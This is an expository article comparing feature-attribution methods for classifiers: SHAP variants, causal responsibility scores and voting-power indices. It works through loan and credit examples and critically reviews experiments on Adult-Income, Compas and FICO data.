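A feature's score is now the probability that adding it makes the coalition sufficient when features join in random order. The Shapley–Shubik index measures a voter's power in the same way, using winning coalitions instead of sufficient ones. Adding a feature to a sufficient coalition never makes it insufficient, so every contribution is 0 or 1 and contributions cannot cancel each other out. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

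For AND at (0,1), the repaired scores are 1 and 0. For the function with two switches at (0,0,1,1), they are 1/6 for $x_1$, 2/3 for $x_2$, 0 for $x_3$ and 1/6 for $x_4$. These scores rank the features in the same order as their responsibilities.

After the repair, the two theories give 0 to the same features but can still give the others different scores. The repaired scores still divide credit, always summing to 1, and don't measure how close the outcome was. For two features at (1,1), each gets 1/2 under both OR and AND, whereas responsibility gives each 1/2 under OR and 1 under AND. In the election with eleven voters, each winning vote gets 1/11 at 11–0 and 1/6 at 6–5, the same as the ordinary Shapley values against a reference in which everyone votes the other way.

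The repair also loses information that SHAP provides. The scores are never negative, so they can't show which features counted against the outcome. They no longer add up to the difference between the output and its average, so they can't divide the 40,000 dollars of a house valuation among its features. A coalition that makes the output 99.9% certain is worth 0, the same as an empty one. The repaired scores are also harder to compute, since Létoffé and colleagues prove this is NP-hard for a class of circuits on which ordinary SHAP takes polynomial time. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, drop Shapley's formula and calculate scores directly from the minimal sufficient sets, which also gives irrelevant features 0.

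### Sufficiency judged from a sample

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) turns the stronger repair into a tool called nuSHAP. It samples random orders of the features and estimates how often adding each feature makes a coalition sufficient. Checking sufficiency against every possible input would take too long for a large model, so nuSHAP treats a coalition as sufficient if every sampled input that agrees with the instance on those features has the same output as the instance.

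They compared nuSHAP with the SHAP tool on ten tabular datasets and the MNIST images of handwritten digits, giving both tools the same samples. They compared the five highest-ranked features, with most of the weight on the first three. They report essentially no correlation between the two rankings and regard this as conclusive practical evidence of SHAP's flaws. The result is good evidence that the choice of value function matters outside artificial examples. But two methods that measure different things can disagree without either being wrong, and the comparison includes no independent measure of which features mattered.

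Sampling also weakens the guarantee about irrelevant features. Suppose that $f=x_1$, the instance is (0,1), and the only other input in the sample is (1,0). The two inputs differ in their output and in both features. Either feature alone separates the instance from the only counterexample, so nuSHAP treats both {1} and {2} as sufficient and gives each feature 1/2, even though the model ignores $x_2$. SHAP with marginal expectations would give $x_2$ a score of 0, so on correlated data nuSHAP can credit an unused feature where ordinary SHAP doesn't.

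### An irrelevant feature with responsibility 1/3

Responsibility can fail the same test under the original Halpern–Pearl definition. Consider $x_2\vee(x_1\wedge\neg x_3)$ at (1,1,1), where the output is 1. Changing $x_2$ alone changes the output to 0, and {2} is the only minimal change set and the only minimal sufficient set, so the other two features are irrelevant.

This is the loaded-gun example in another notation, with $x_1$ standing for A loading B's gun, $x_2$ for C's shot and $x_3$ for B not shooting. As before, the original definition gives $x_1$ a responsibility of 1/3, under the contingency that sets $x_2$ and $x_3$ to 0. The updated definition gives it 0, because changing $x_2$ alone changes the output.

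| Feature | Responsibility, original definition | Responsibility, updated definition | SHAP, uniform background | SHAP, reference (0,0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1/24 | 1/3 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 5/12 | 5/6 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | −1/12 | −1/6 |

Both versions of SHAP give non-zero scores to both irrelevant features, even though the reference (0,0,0) has a different output from the instance. With a uniform background, the score for $x_3$ also has a larger magnitude than the score for $x_1$, although every version of responsibility gives $x_3$ a score of zero.

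The original definition can credit an irrelevant feature, but it never gives 0 to a relevant one, because every part of a cause under the modified definition is also a cause under the original. The credit it gives $x_1$ is still unhelpful to someone who wants to change the output, because the score of 1/3 suggests making three changes, when changing $x_2$ alone is enough and also changing $x_3$ would undo the effect.

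The choice of definition still matters in current work. In *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, Bertossi (2026) explains responsibility for a binary classifier with a test that checks the contingency only as a whole. That test would give $x_1$ a responsibility of 1/3. Bertossi connects the score to fault diagnosis, where a minimal diagnosis is a set of components, none superfluous, whose failure would account for a system's behaviour. He states that a component is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to a minimal diagnosis.

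The statement holds for the fault models he considers because a diagnosis stays valid when one more component is assumed to be broken. In such models, if a contingency leaves the outcome unchanged, so does every part of it, so checking the whole is enough. Classifiers don't always have this property. At (1,1,1), changing $x_2$ alters the output and changing $x_3$ as well restores it, so each part of the contingency must be checked separately.

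## One refused loan scored by responsibility and five voting-power indices

A single output can have many minimal change sets, and a score must reduce them to one number per feature. Responsibility depends only on the size of the smallest set that contains the feature. Game theorists have devised other summaries, called power indices, to measure how much influence each voter in an assembly has. Biradar and colleagues apply responsibility and five of these indices to the same refused loan.

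### The applicant and the four minimal change sets

The model looks at the applicant's age, credit score and bank balance and at the purpose of the loan. It approves the loan if at least one of these rules holds:

- The applicant is under 20 and the loan is for education.
- The applicant is over 30, the loan is for real estate and the credit score is above 700.
- The credit score is above 700 and the balance is above 300,000.
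- The applicant is over 25 and the balance is above 1,000,000.

The applicant is 22 and wants a loan for real estate, with a credit score of 0 and a balance of 50,000. No rule holds, so the model refuses the loan. No single feature change would reverse the refusal, but four pairs of changes would.

| Minimal change set | Changes that would get the loan |
|---|---|
| Age and purpose | Under 20, for education |
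| Age and credit | Over 30, credit above 700 |
| Balance and credit | Balance above 300,000, credit above 700 |
| Age and balance | Over 25, balance above 1,000,000 |

Changing purpose and credit together achieves nothing at age 22 with this balance, and neither does changing purpose and balance.

### What a coalition is worth

All six scores rest on one value function, which is 1 if changing the features in a coalition $S$ can alter the output and 0 if it can't:

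$$v(S)=\max_{x'\,:\,x'_{N\setminus S}=x_{N\setminus S}}\lvert f(x')-f(x)\rvert.$$

The input $x'$ may differ from the instance $x$ only in the features in $S$. SHAP's value function instead fixes the features in $S$ and averages the output over the others. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces SHAP's misleading rankings to this difference. A power index measures how often a voter is critical to a winning coalition, whereas SHAP measures changes in the expected output, which can occur even when the feature is never critical.

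Taking a maximum removes the need for a background distribution. It also makes the value function monotone, because a coalition that can change the output can still do so after more features are added. SHAP's expected output can rise or fall as a coalition grows, so "the smallest coalition that works" has no clear meaning for SHAP.

With this value function, Shapley averaging gives the same scores as the stronger repair of SHAP, which counts only coalitions that guarantee the output. A coalition can alter the output exactly when the features outside the coalition don't guarantee that output. If a feature is critical to altering the output in one joining order, it is critical to guaranteeing the output in the reverse order, so the two Shapley averages are equal.

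The maximum treats all changes alike, even a move from age 22 to 19, which no applicant can make. The scores also don't show which way a value has to change. Age has to fall in one of the four pairs and rise in two others, but its score is a single positive number.

Biradar and colleagues also see an advantage in giving a categorical feature such as purpose one score, whereas the SHAP tool gives a separate weight to each possible value. Their method produces one score because it treats purpose as one player, which a Shapley value can also do, as in their own Shapley–Shubik scores.

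### Six summaries of the same four sets

Three of the indices use only the minimal change sets. The other three use every coalition in which the feature is critical, meaning that changing the whole coalition can alter the output but changing only its other features can't. Four of the indices divide by the number of coalitions that contain a given feature, which is $2^{n-1}$ for $n$ features and 8 here.

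| Index | What it calculates for a feature | Age | Balance | Credit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1 over the size of its smallest minimal change set | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Holler–Packel | Number of minimal change sets that contain it, divided by 8 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Deegan–Packel | The same count, with each set weighted by 1 over its size | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
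| Banzhaf | Number of coalitions in which it is critical, divided by 8 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Johnston | The same count, with each coalition split equally among its critical features | 0.438 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.063 |
| Shapley–Shubik | Chance that it is critical when features join in random order | 0.417 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

Age belongs to three of the four pairs and is critical in each. It is also critical in two coalitions of three, those containing age, purpose and either credit or balance. It is not critical once both balance and credit have changed, because those two are enough alone. The Shapley–Shubik index gives a weight of 1/12 to each coalition of two or three and 1/4 to the coalition of all four, so age scores 5/12, or 0.417. Balance and credit score 3/12 each because each is critical in three coalitions, and purpose scores 1/12 because it is critical in one.

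Responsibility gives all four features 0.5 because changing any one alone would not get the loan approved, but changing it together with some other feature would. The five voting-power indices rank age first and purpose last. The equal responsibility scores correctly reflect that the applicant needs two changes to get the loan, whichever feature she starts with. They don't show which two, and a third of the possible pairs would fail.

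### Deleting two rules

Biradar and colleagues then delete the last two rules. The only minimal change sets left are {age, purpose} and {age, credit}. The bank balance no longer matters, and every index gives it 0.

| Index | Age with four rules | Age with two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Holler–Packel | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Deegan–Packel | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| Banzhaf | 0.625 | 0.75 |
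| Johnston | 0.438 | 0.5 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.417 | 0.667 |

Age's responsibility doesn't change because the smallest set containing age still has two members. Age is now in two pairs instead of three, but responsibility doesn't depend on the number of pairs.

The two rule deletions change age's Shapley–Shubik index in opposite directions, with a net rise. Deleting the rule about applicants over 25 removes the pair of age and balance, which lowers the index from 5/12 to 4/12. Then deleting the rule about credit and balance removes the only way to get the loan without changing age. Age is now critical in every coalition that can alter the output, and its index doubles to 8/12.

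Biradar and colleagues think a feature should lose importance when it appears in fewer minimal change sets, so they prefer the indices that fall here. They report that Banzhaf and Johnston fall too, but under their own formulas both rise, as the table shows, and only Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel fall. The values they print, 0.375 and 0.25, match a count that omits coalitions containing the balance but still divides by 8.

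Whether age should lose importance is also debatable. Under the two remaining rules, being 22 guarantees a refusal whatever the other features are. Under the original four it did not, because a good credit score and a large balance were enough for a loan. The index that rises would be more useful to an applicant who wants to know whether her age guaranteed the refusal, while the indices that fall would be more useful to one who wants to know how many routes to a loan involve her age.

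### The axioms behind responsibility

Biradar and colleagues prove that responsibility is the only index with five properties.

- Minimum size monotonicity: a feature whose smallest minimal change set is smaller gets at least as high a score, and features whose smallest sets are equal in size get equal scores. This applies across models as well as within one.
- Unit efficiency: a feature that can alter the output alone scores 1.
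- Symmetry: relabelling the features does not change their scores.
- Null feature: a feature in no minimal change set scores 0.
- Contraction: if several features, none of them null, merge into one, the merged feature scores no more than the sum of their separate scores. It scores exactly the sum if the merged features form a smallest minimal change set for each of them.

The refused loan illustrates contraction. Age and balance form a minimal change set, so a merged feature that controls both could change the output alone. It would score 1, the sum of their separate scores of 0.5. Purpose and credit don't form such a set, and a feature that merged them would still need age or balance to change. It would score 0.5, less than the sum of their separate scores, which is 1.

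The proof starts with a model that has a single minimal change set. Merging the set's members gives one feature, which scores 1 by unit efficiency. By contraction the members' scores sum to 1, and by symmetry they are equal, so each member scores 1 divided by the size of the set. For any other model, minimum size monotonicity allows discarding every set except a smallest one containing the feature being scored, leaving the first case.

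They characterise the Shapley value using H. Peyton Young's 1985 axioms, which replace additivity with a monotonicity property. The Shapley value and responsibility share two axioms and differ in the others.

| Matter | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled features | Scores unchanged | Scores unchanged |
| A feature that never makes a difference | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the scores | 1 for a feature that works alone, with a limit on gains from merging | Scores sum to the worth of the full coalition |
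| Comparison between models | Depends only on the size of the smallest set | Higher if the feature adds at least as much to every coalition |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, treats choosing a method as choosing which axioms to keep. This is a useful way to read the theorem because it identifies minimum size monotonicity as the axiom a critic has to reject. That axiom already states that only the size of the smallest set matters. Anyone who thinks the number of sets should count will reject it, and the uniqueness proof gives them no reason to accept it.

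No symmetric score can give null features 0, always sum to 1 over the features, and depend, for each feature, only on the minimal change sets containing it. If {1,2} is the only minimal change set, features 1 and 2 would each get 1/2. Adding {3,4} as a second minimal change set doesn't alter the sets containing 1 or 2, so they would keep 1/2 each. By the same reasoning, features 3 and 4 would also get 1/2 each, making the total 2 rather than 1.

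Shapley–Shubik scores keep a fixed total because a feature's score can depend on sets that don't contain it. Purpose belongs to the same single pair before and after the two rules disappear, but its Shapley–Shubik score doubles from 1/12 to 1/6. Its responsibility, Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel scores stay the same.

### The objection that responsibility is too coarse

In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), Baier, Funke and Majumdar object that responsibility ignores how many sets contain a player. In their example, player 1 chooses between two versions of a game. In one, players 2 and 3 each choose a side of a coin without seeing the other's choice. In the other, a coin is tossed, and player 3 sees the result before choosing a side. The outcome to avoid is that the two sides differ.

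No player alone can guarantee avoiding it. Players 1 and 3 can together, by choosing the second version and matching the coin. Players 2 and 3 can too, if they agree on a side in advance and player 3 matches the coin when the second version comes up. Each player's smallest responsible coalition has two members, so all three have responsibility 1/2, although both coalitions need player 3.

To repair this, Baier and colleagues assign a worth of 1 to any group that contains a responsible coalition and 0 to any other group, and then take Shapley values. Players 1 and 2 get 1/6 each and player 3 gets 2/3. Once the two rules are deleted, the Shapley–Shubik scores of purpose, credit and age match these values, because the sets have the same pattern. The match is expected because Baier and colleagues prove that, when a causal model is translated into a game, one of their kinds of responsible coalition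 is exactly a minimal change set. For a classifier with independent features, their repair is the Shapley–Shubik index.

*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) gives the general reasoning that a cause in many minimal sets depends less on any particular partner and so has more influence. It also describes a similar repair for software verification. In a system that leaves some choices open, one player controls the choices in a selected group of states and tries to meet the specification, while an opponent controls the rest. The group is worth 1 if the first player can always succeed, and a state's importance is its Shapley value in this game.

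Unlike degree of responsibility, the repaired scores don't show how close the outcome was. They divide a fixed total, as the Shapley values for the elections do. Each winning voter in a 7–4 election gets 1/7 (Baier and colleagues print 1/4, but seven equal shares of 1 are 1/7). Baier and colleagues acknowledge that Chockler and Halpern designed degree of responsibility for comparison across models, while their own value compares players within one model. The rise in age's score from 0.417 to 0.667 therefore needs careful reading, since fewer features share the same total after the deletion.

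The repair also ignores pre-emption. Suzy and Billy each get 1/2 for the broken bottle, though only Suzy's rock hits it. Baier and colleagues defend this with the example of two assassins who shoot the same person at the same time, neither knowing of the other. They would hold both assassins responsible, even though one bullet may arrive first. This is a reasonable view of moral responsibility, but it doesn't settle which factor produced an output. The disagreement has no effect for a classifier described only by its inputs and output.

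Simply counting sets would be a worse repair. Suppose a feature can alter the output alone in one model but needs any one of three partners in another. From the first model to the second, responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2 and the Shapley–Shubik index from 1 to 3/4. The Deegan–Packel sum, before dividing by $2^{n-1}$, rises from 1 to 3/2, and the Holler–Packel count rises from 1 to 3. Holler–Packel gives its lowest positive score to the most decisive features, those that can alter the output alone, because any larger set containing such a feature is not minimal and the feature therefore belongs to only one minimal change set.

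*Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about database queries, suggests a more flexible family of scores that sum over minimal sets, giving each set a weight that depends on its size. If the weights fall steeply enough as sets get larger, features rank first by the size of their smallest set, as under responsibility, and the number of sets only breaks ties. In the refused loan, age would then rank ahead of balance and credit, and purpose would rank last. A score with such weights would never rank a decisive feature below an indecisive one. None of the experiments below tests such a score.

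### Agreement on the Adult-Income data

Biradar and colleagues compared the six indices on census data. They trained a decision tree of depth 5 on about 30,000 people to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The tree was right about 84% of the time on new cases, and they calculated the scores exactly for 1,000 randomly chosen people. To decide whether a coalition could alter the output, they tried replacement values they had picked by examining the tree. Picking values this way would be much harder with a complex model.

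Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of scores agree. It is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when no feature has a positive score in both. Responsibility and Shapley–Shubik had a mean similarity of 0.959, with a standard deviation of 0.018. Shapley–Shubik and Johnston were almost identical, at 0.999. Holler–Packel was less similar to Shapley–Shubik, at 0.802.

A cosine similarity of 0.959 suggests closer agreement than there is. For the refused loan, the similarity between responsibility and Shapley–Shubik is 0.90, although one ranks the features and the other leaves them all tied. The same problem appears for one person in the census data, who has eight relevant features. Responsibility gives 0.5 to seven of them and 0.33 to occupation. The Shapley–Shubik scores of those seven range from 0.066 for weekly hours to 0.243 for capital gain, yet the similarity is still about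 0.89. Cosine similarity tends to be high when all scores are positive, so a comparison of rankings would have been more informative.

The second test checked whether changing an index's top $k$ features could alter the prediction (necessity) and whether fixing them guaranteed the same prediction (sufficiency). The ceiling is the share of people for whom at least one set of $k$ features would pass.

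| Index | Necessity, top 1 | Necessity, top 2 | Necessity, top 3 | Sufficiency, top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.804 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.980 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.860 |
| Deegan–Packel | 0.879 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.858 |
| Holler–Packel | 0.305 | 0.792 | 1.000 | 0.403 |
| Ceiling | 0.980 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.862 |

Responsibility and Shapley–Shubik both reach the ceiling of 0.980 for the top feature. Their definitions guarantee this on any data, so the equal scores are not evidence that the indices agree in practice. If one feature can alter the output alone and another can't, responsibility gives the first 1 and the second at most 1/2. Shapley–Shubik also ranks the first higher, because that feature is critical whenever it joins a coalition that can't yet alter the output. The second is critical in only some of those cases, and never after the first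 has joined.

For 98% of the people, at least one feature could change the prediction by itself, but the Holler–Packel index ranked such a feature first for only 30.5%. This is strong evidence against counting sets without regard to their size.

Responsibility and Shapley–Shubik differ from the second feature onwards, and the differences depend heavily on tie-breaking. Biradar and colleagues broke ties by the order of the columns in the dataset. For the person with seven tied features, responsibility therefore selected age and employment, which happen to form a minimal change set, while Shapley–Shubik selected age and capital gain, which don't. Responsibility's small lead at $k=2$ is thus partly due to column order, as they acknowledge. At $k=3$ the order helped less, and responsibility's top features were sufficient for 80.4% of people, compared with 86.0% for Shapley–Shubik. Averaging the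 results over random tie-breaks would have removed the effect of column order.

A small tree also makes agreement more likely. It tests at most five features for any prediction, so five features are always enough to guarantee the output, and here changing one was nearly always enough to alter it. The experiment supports using either index to find a decisive feature when one exists. It provides little evidence about models whose outputs change only when many features change together, where the number and size of the sets could matter far more. All six indices are also hard to calculate exactly in general.

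### Responsibility from minimal sufficient sets

In their companion paper, Biradar and colleagues apply the responsibility, Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel formulas to minimal sufficient sets. The two kinds of set contain the same features overall, but the features' scores can differ between them. In their example, the model approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has a balance above 50,000. The applicant is 30, wants the loan for education, and has a credit score of 750 and a balance of 60,000.

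Either credit or balance alone guarantees approval, and age and purpose together also guarantee it. Reversing the approval requires changing three features: credit, balance, and either age or purpose.

| Feature | Responsibility from change sets | Responsibility from sufficient sets | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 1/3 | 1 | 5/12 |
| Balance | 1/3 | 1 | 5/12 |
| Age | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
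| Purpose | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |

The middle column measures how few features have to stay fixed to guarantee the output, whereas Chockler and Halpern's score measures how few have to change to undo it. For two features at (1,1), the familiar values swap, so each feature scores 1 under OR and 1/2 under AND. In the refused loan, deleting the rules also raises age's score on the new measure from 1/2 to 1, because being 22 then guarantees a refusal. Shapley–Shubik gives the same scores whether it is computed from the sets of features that guarantee the output or from the sets that can undo it, for the reason given earlier.

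Other researchers use the Holler–Packel count of minimal sufficient sets under the name formal feature attribution. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) adopts it and calls it an unbiased measure of a feature's influence. For the approved applicant, however, the count gives all four features the same score, even though credit alone guarantees approval and age does so only in combination with purpose.

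Biradar and colleagues tested their scores on classifiers built to deceive SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a classifier's outputs near the instance. Both methods query the classifier at artificial inputs, and an attack by Dylan Slack and colleagues exploits this. The attacker's classifier uses only a sensitive feature, such as race, for inputs it classifies as real, and harmless features for all others. The artificial queries therefore make it look unbiased.

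The Compas dataset contains the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. In the attack on SHAP with two harmless features, SHAP ranked race first for 41.6% of defendants. Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel did so for 86.7%, and responsibility did so for 94.6%. In the attack on LIME, LIME never ranked race in its top three, but Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel ranked it first for 84.5% of defendants, and responsibility did so for 92.1%.

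Responsibility's lead over the other two scores is misleading because tied features shared a rank. In the attack on SHAP, responsibility also ranked one of the harmless features first for 60.8% of defendants, compared with 14.6% under Holler–Packel. In a similar attack on LIME using German credit data, all three scores ranked gender first for every applicant. Responsibility also ranked the harmless feature joint first for 46% of them, which the other two never did. An auditor looking for hidden discrimination would find the sensitive feature with any of the three scores, but responsibility would also flag more harmless features.

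The experiments also don't compare causal scores with Shapley values on equal terms. Biradar and colleagues calculated the minimal sufficient sets from the classifier's structure, including the part that detects artificial inputs, while SHAP and LIME could only query the classifier. They didn't include a Shapley average over sufficient coalitions, which would have had the same access to the structure. Their results are good evidence that exact analysis of a model resists attacks aimed at sampling, whichever formula turns the sets into scores.

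## Credit-risk and fraud predictions explained by a responsibility score and by SHAP

Degree of responsibility counts how many features must change but ignores how many of their possible values would work. *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates the problem with an 18-year-old plumber who is refused a bank loan. He would get the loan if he were 25, so his age has responsibility 1. That score seems too high if 25 is the only age that works. In *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020) address this problem by adding a probability distribution over applicants, and they compare the resulting score with SHAP on two financial datasets.

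### Redrawing one feature

Let $L$ be a classifier that outputs 1 for a bad outcome, such as a refusal, and 0 for a good one. The simpler of their two scores, COUNTER, keeps every feature of the instance $x$ except feature $i$, redraws that one from the distribution, and measures the expected change in the output:

$$\mathrm{COUNTER}_i(x)=L(x)-E\bigl[L(z)\mid z_{N\setminus\{i\}}=x_{N\setminus\{i\}}\bigr].$$

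For a refused applicant, $L(x)=1$, so COUNTER is the probability that the redraw gets her the loan.

The distribution matters because rare values can make poor explanations. Suppose an American bank refuses Alice a loan, and a clerk searches the records of millions of past customers and finds one who got the loan and differed from Alice only in being born in Luxembourg. Alice's birthplace therefore passes the but-for test and has responsibility 1. But very few of the bank's customers come from Luxembourg, and the bank refused nearly everyone else who differed from Alice only in birthplace. She would almost never get the loan if her birthplace were redrawn from the distribution, so birthplace has a COUNTER score close to 0.

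This remedy also makes a feature's score depend on how common its values are, because the redraw can return the applicant's own value. Suppose adding a guarantor would reverse a refusal. If 10% of applicants have a guarantor, the feature scores 0.1, and if 90% do, it scores 0.9, even though the classifier and the applicant are the same. This difference is useful to an applicant who wants to compare herself with others, but misleading if she wants to know whether a guarantor would help.

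### Adding a contingency

COUNTER is 0 for every feature when no single change can reverse the refusal. In another of Bertossi and colleagues' examples, Alice is 30, and lenders have recently made inquiries about her credit history. Having no inquiries in the last seven days would not get her the loan at 30, but it would at 35. Their second score, RESP, covers such cases by searching for a contingency:

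1. Calculate COUNTER for feature $i$. If it isn't 0, it is the RESP score.
2. Otherwise, change one other feature to a value that leaves the output as it was, then redraw feature $i$ and measure the expected change. Try every other feature and every such value.
3. If the result is always 0, change two other features, then three, and so on until some contingency gives a non-zero result.
4. Take the largest expected change among the contingencies of that size, $k$, and divide it by $1+k$.

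If 60% of applicants have no recent inquiries, and only that value would work for Alice at 35, her inquiries score 0.6/2 = 0.3.

For binary features with a uniform distribution, redrawing a feature flips it half the time, so RESP is half of $1/(k+1)$. At (1,1), each feature scores 1/4 under OR and 1/2 under AND. RESP checks the contingency only as a whole, so it still gives loading the unfired gun a positive score, 1/6 instead of 1/3.

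With unequal probabilities, RESP can reverse the ranking that responsibility gives. The plumber would also get the loan if he earned more and lived in Brooklyn, so his income has responsibility 1/2. Suppose that 3% of applicants are 25 and that 40% earn enough to qualify this second way. Age then has a RESP score of 0.03 and income has 0.4/2 = 0.2, so income ranks first even though changing his age alone would get him the loan.

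The stopping rule can also raise a feature's score when the feature becomes less decisive. If one applicant in 10,000 was born in Luxembourg, Alice's birthplace scores 0.0001 and the search ends. If the bank now refuses people from Luxembourg too, COUNTER falls to 0 and the search moves on to contingencies with one change. Birthplace could then score almost 1/2, if nearly any other birthplace would get her the loan at a higher income.

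Step 4 also brings back part of the Luxembourg problem. RESP weights the redrawn feature's values by their probability but chooses the contingency's values only by the size of their effect, so a contingency in which Alice comes from Luxembourg counts as much as one in which she is five years older. Averaging over contingencies, as Urbaniak and colleagues do, would avoid this, but their score has the opposite fault of crediting features that merely join a set.

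### The last level of the SHAP sum

COUNTER appears inside SHAP when both use the same distribution. The terms of a Shapley value fall into $n$ levels according to the size of the coalition that the feature joins. At the last level, the feature joins a coalition of all the others. Its marginal contribution there is the actual output minus the expected output with only that feature left open, which is COUNTER. The feature comes last in $1/n$ of the orders, so

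$$\text{last level of SHAP}_i=\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{COUNTER}_i.$$

For AND at (1,1) with a uniform background, each feature has a COUNTER score of 1/2 and a SHAP score of 3/8, of which 1/4 comes from the case where the feature joins last and 1/8 from the case where it joins first. For OR at the same point, COUNTER is 0 and SHAP is 1/8, all from the case where the feature joins first. The two scores can rank features differently because SHAP also counts the earlier levels, where several features are still open.

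### Different distributions for the two scores

Bertossi and colleagues consider two ways to estimate the distribution from data. The product distribution draws each feature independently, with the frequencies observed in the data, so it covers every combination of values but loses the correlations between features. The empirical distribution contains only the recorded applicants, so it preserves correlations but gives every unseen combination a probability of 0.

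They used the product distribution for RESP and the empirical distribution for SHAP. Computing exact SHAP scores on the product distribution is intractable in general, but COUNTER needs only one run of the classifier for each value of the feature. On the empirical distribution, they could calculate SHAP for up to about 30 features, but RESP was nearly always 0. A non-zero COUNTER score on that distribution requires a record that matches the applicant in every feature except one.

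Their theorem makes this precise. Let the data have $N$ records, let feature $j$ have $|D_j|$ possible values, and allow contingencies of at most $c$ features. For a randomly chosen instance, the probability that any feature has a non-zero RESP score is at most

$$\frac{N\,\bigl(1+\sum_j|D_j|\bigr)^{c+1}}{\prod_j|D_j|}.$$

With 10,000 records, 30 features of ten values each and up to eight changes, Bertossi and colleagues' formula gives a bound of about 2 in 10,000, not the 2 in 100,000 they print. The theorem also assumes that the instance is drawn uniformly from all possible combinations of feature values, most of which match no real applicant. Real applicants resemble one another more, so the bound may not hold for them, though a match on all but one of 30 features would still be uncommon.

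The same shortage of near matches affects SHAP. Its last level is COUNTER divided by $n$, so it also vanishes when no record differs from the applicant in only one feature. The SHAP scores in these experiments therefore largely lacked the part that most resembles RESP.

A compromise is to start from a simple distribution and rule out impossible combinations. Bertossi (2020), in *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning*, gives the example of a person aged 20 or under with an overdraft of more than 50 million dollars. Impossible combinations get probability 0, and the remaining probabilities increase proportionally so that they sum to 1.

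Even one such constraint can change both scores a lot. The table shows them for AND at (1,1), first with all four inputs equally likely and then with (0,1) ruled out.

| Distribution | RESP, $x_1$ | RESP, $x_2$ | SHAP, $x_1$ | SHAP, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four inputs | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Without (0,1) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 7/12 |

If (0,1) is impossible, $x_2=1$ implies $x_1=1$, so redrawing $x_1$ alone can't change the output. But the program would output 0 if someone entered (0,1). Whether to exclude (0,1) depends on whether the question is about the program or the people it describes, as does the choice between conditional and marginal expectations in SHAP.

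### High-risk predictions on the FICO data

The first dataset comes from a public challenge run by the credit-scoring company FICO to explain credit-risk predictions. It has 23 features for each of 10,459 applicants and records whether they made a payment more than 90 days late. Bertossi and colleagues removed 588 applicants with no feature data and used 1,975 of the others for testing.

The challenge provided a third explanation for comparison. Chaofan Chen and colleagues had designed a model with white-box explanations, which come directly from the model's weights, whereas RESP and SHAP use only the model's outputs. The model sorts the features into ten groups, estimates a risk from each group by logistic regression, and combines the ten estimates in another logistic regression. The explanation consists of the two groups that add most to the final risk and up to two features from each.

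Chen and colleagues' paper lacked some details needed to reproduce the model, and their online demonstration didn't seem to match the paper. Bertossi and colleagues therefore built their own version, which divides each feature into separate ranges instead of overlapping ones. It classified 1,020 test applicants as high risk. Bertossi and colleagues limited contingencies to one feature, and RESP gave no explanation for 101 of these applicants.

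The study compared each method's list of top four features using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Explanations compared | Average Jaccard coefficient |
|---|---|
| White-box and RESP | 0.276 |
| White-box and SHAP | 0.213 |
| RESP and SHAP | 0.263 |

Two four-feature lists have a coefficient of 0.14 if they share one feature and 0.33 if they share two. Lists drawn at random from 23 features would average about 0.11, so all three pairs agree only slightly more than chance would produce. RESP is almost as similar to SHAP as it is to the white-box explanation. These figures don't support the claim in Bertossi and colleagues' introduction that RESP is very close to the white-box explanation.

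The missing RESP explanations may account for part of the low overlap. If the 101 applicants without one were counted as zeros in the averages, RESP's average coefficients for the other applicants are about 0.31 with the white-box explanation and 0.29 with SHAP. SHAP is slightly closer to the white-box explanation on a looser measure, sharing at least one feature with it for 88.5% of applicants, compared with 86.8% for RESP.

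Similarity to the white-box explanation is a weak test, as one of Bertossi and colleagues' own examples shows. An applicant has an external risk estimate of 61, and the model puts the probability of a bad outcome at 0.61. The white-box explanation ranks two features about late payments above the external estimate, but changing either of them alone can't reverse the prediction. Raising the estimate to 81 would reverse it, lowering the predicted risk to about 0.37 according to the weights printed in the paper.

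The external estimate was the second most common top feature under RESP, but it never came first in the white-box explanation, which considers only the weights of the applicant's current values. RESP better identifies what the prediction depended on in this case, where the two disagree, so closeness to the white-box explanation can't measure RESP's quality. Bertossi and colleagues also count it in RESP's favour that its top features varied most from applicant to applicant, but this is weak evidence because features picked at random would vary even more.

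### Why SHAP never ranked the latest inquiry first

The number of months since the latest credit inquiry, not counting the past week, was the most common top feature for both RESP and the white-box explanation. SHAP never ranked it first. Bertossi and colleagues traced this to the effect of adding the feature to very small or very large coalitions.

For each value of this feature, about half of the applicants with that value were high risk, roughly the same share as in the whole test sample. Fixing the feature first therefore barely changed the expected output. Fixing it after most of the other features changed nothing, because by then the empirical distribution had no other applicants left to average over.

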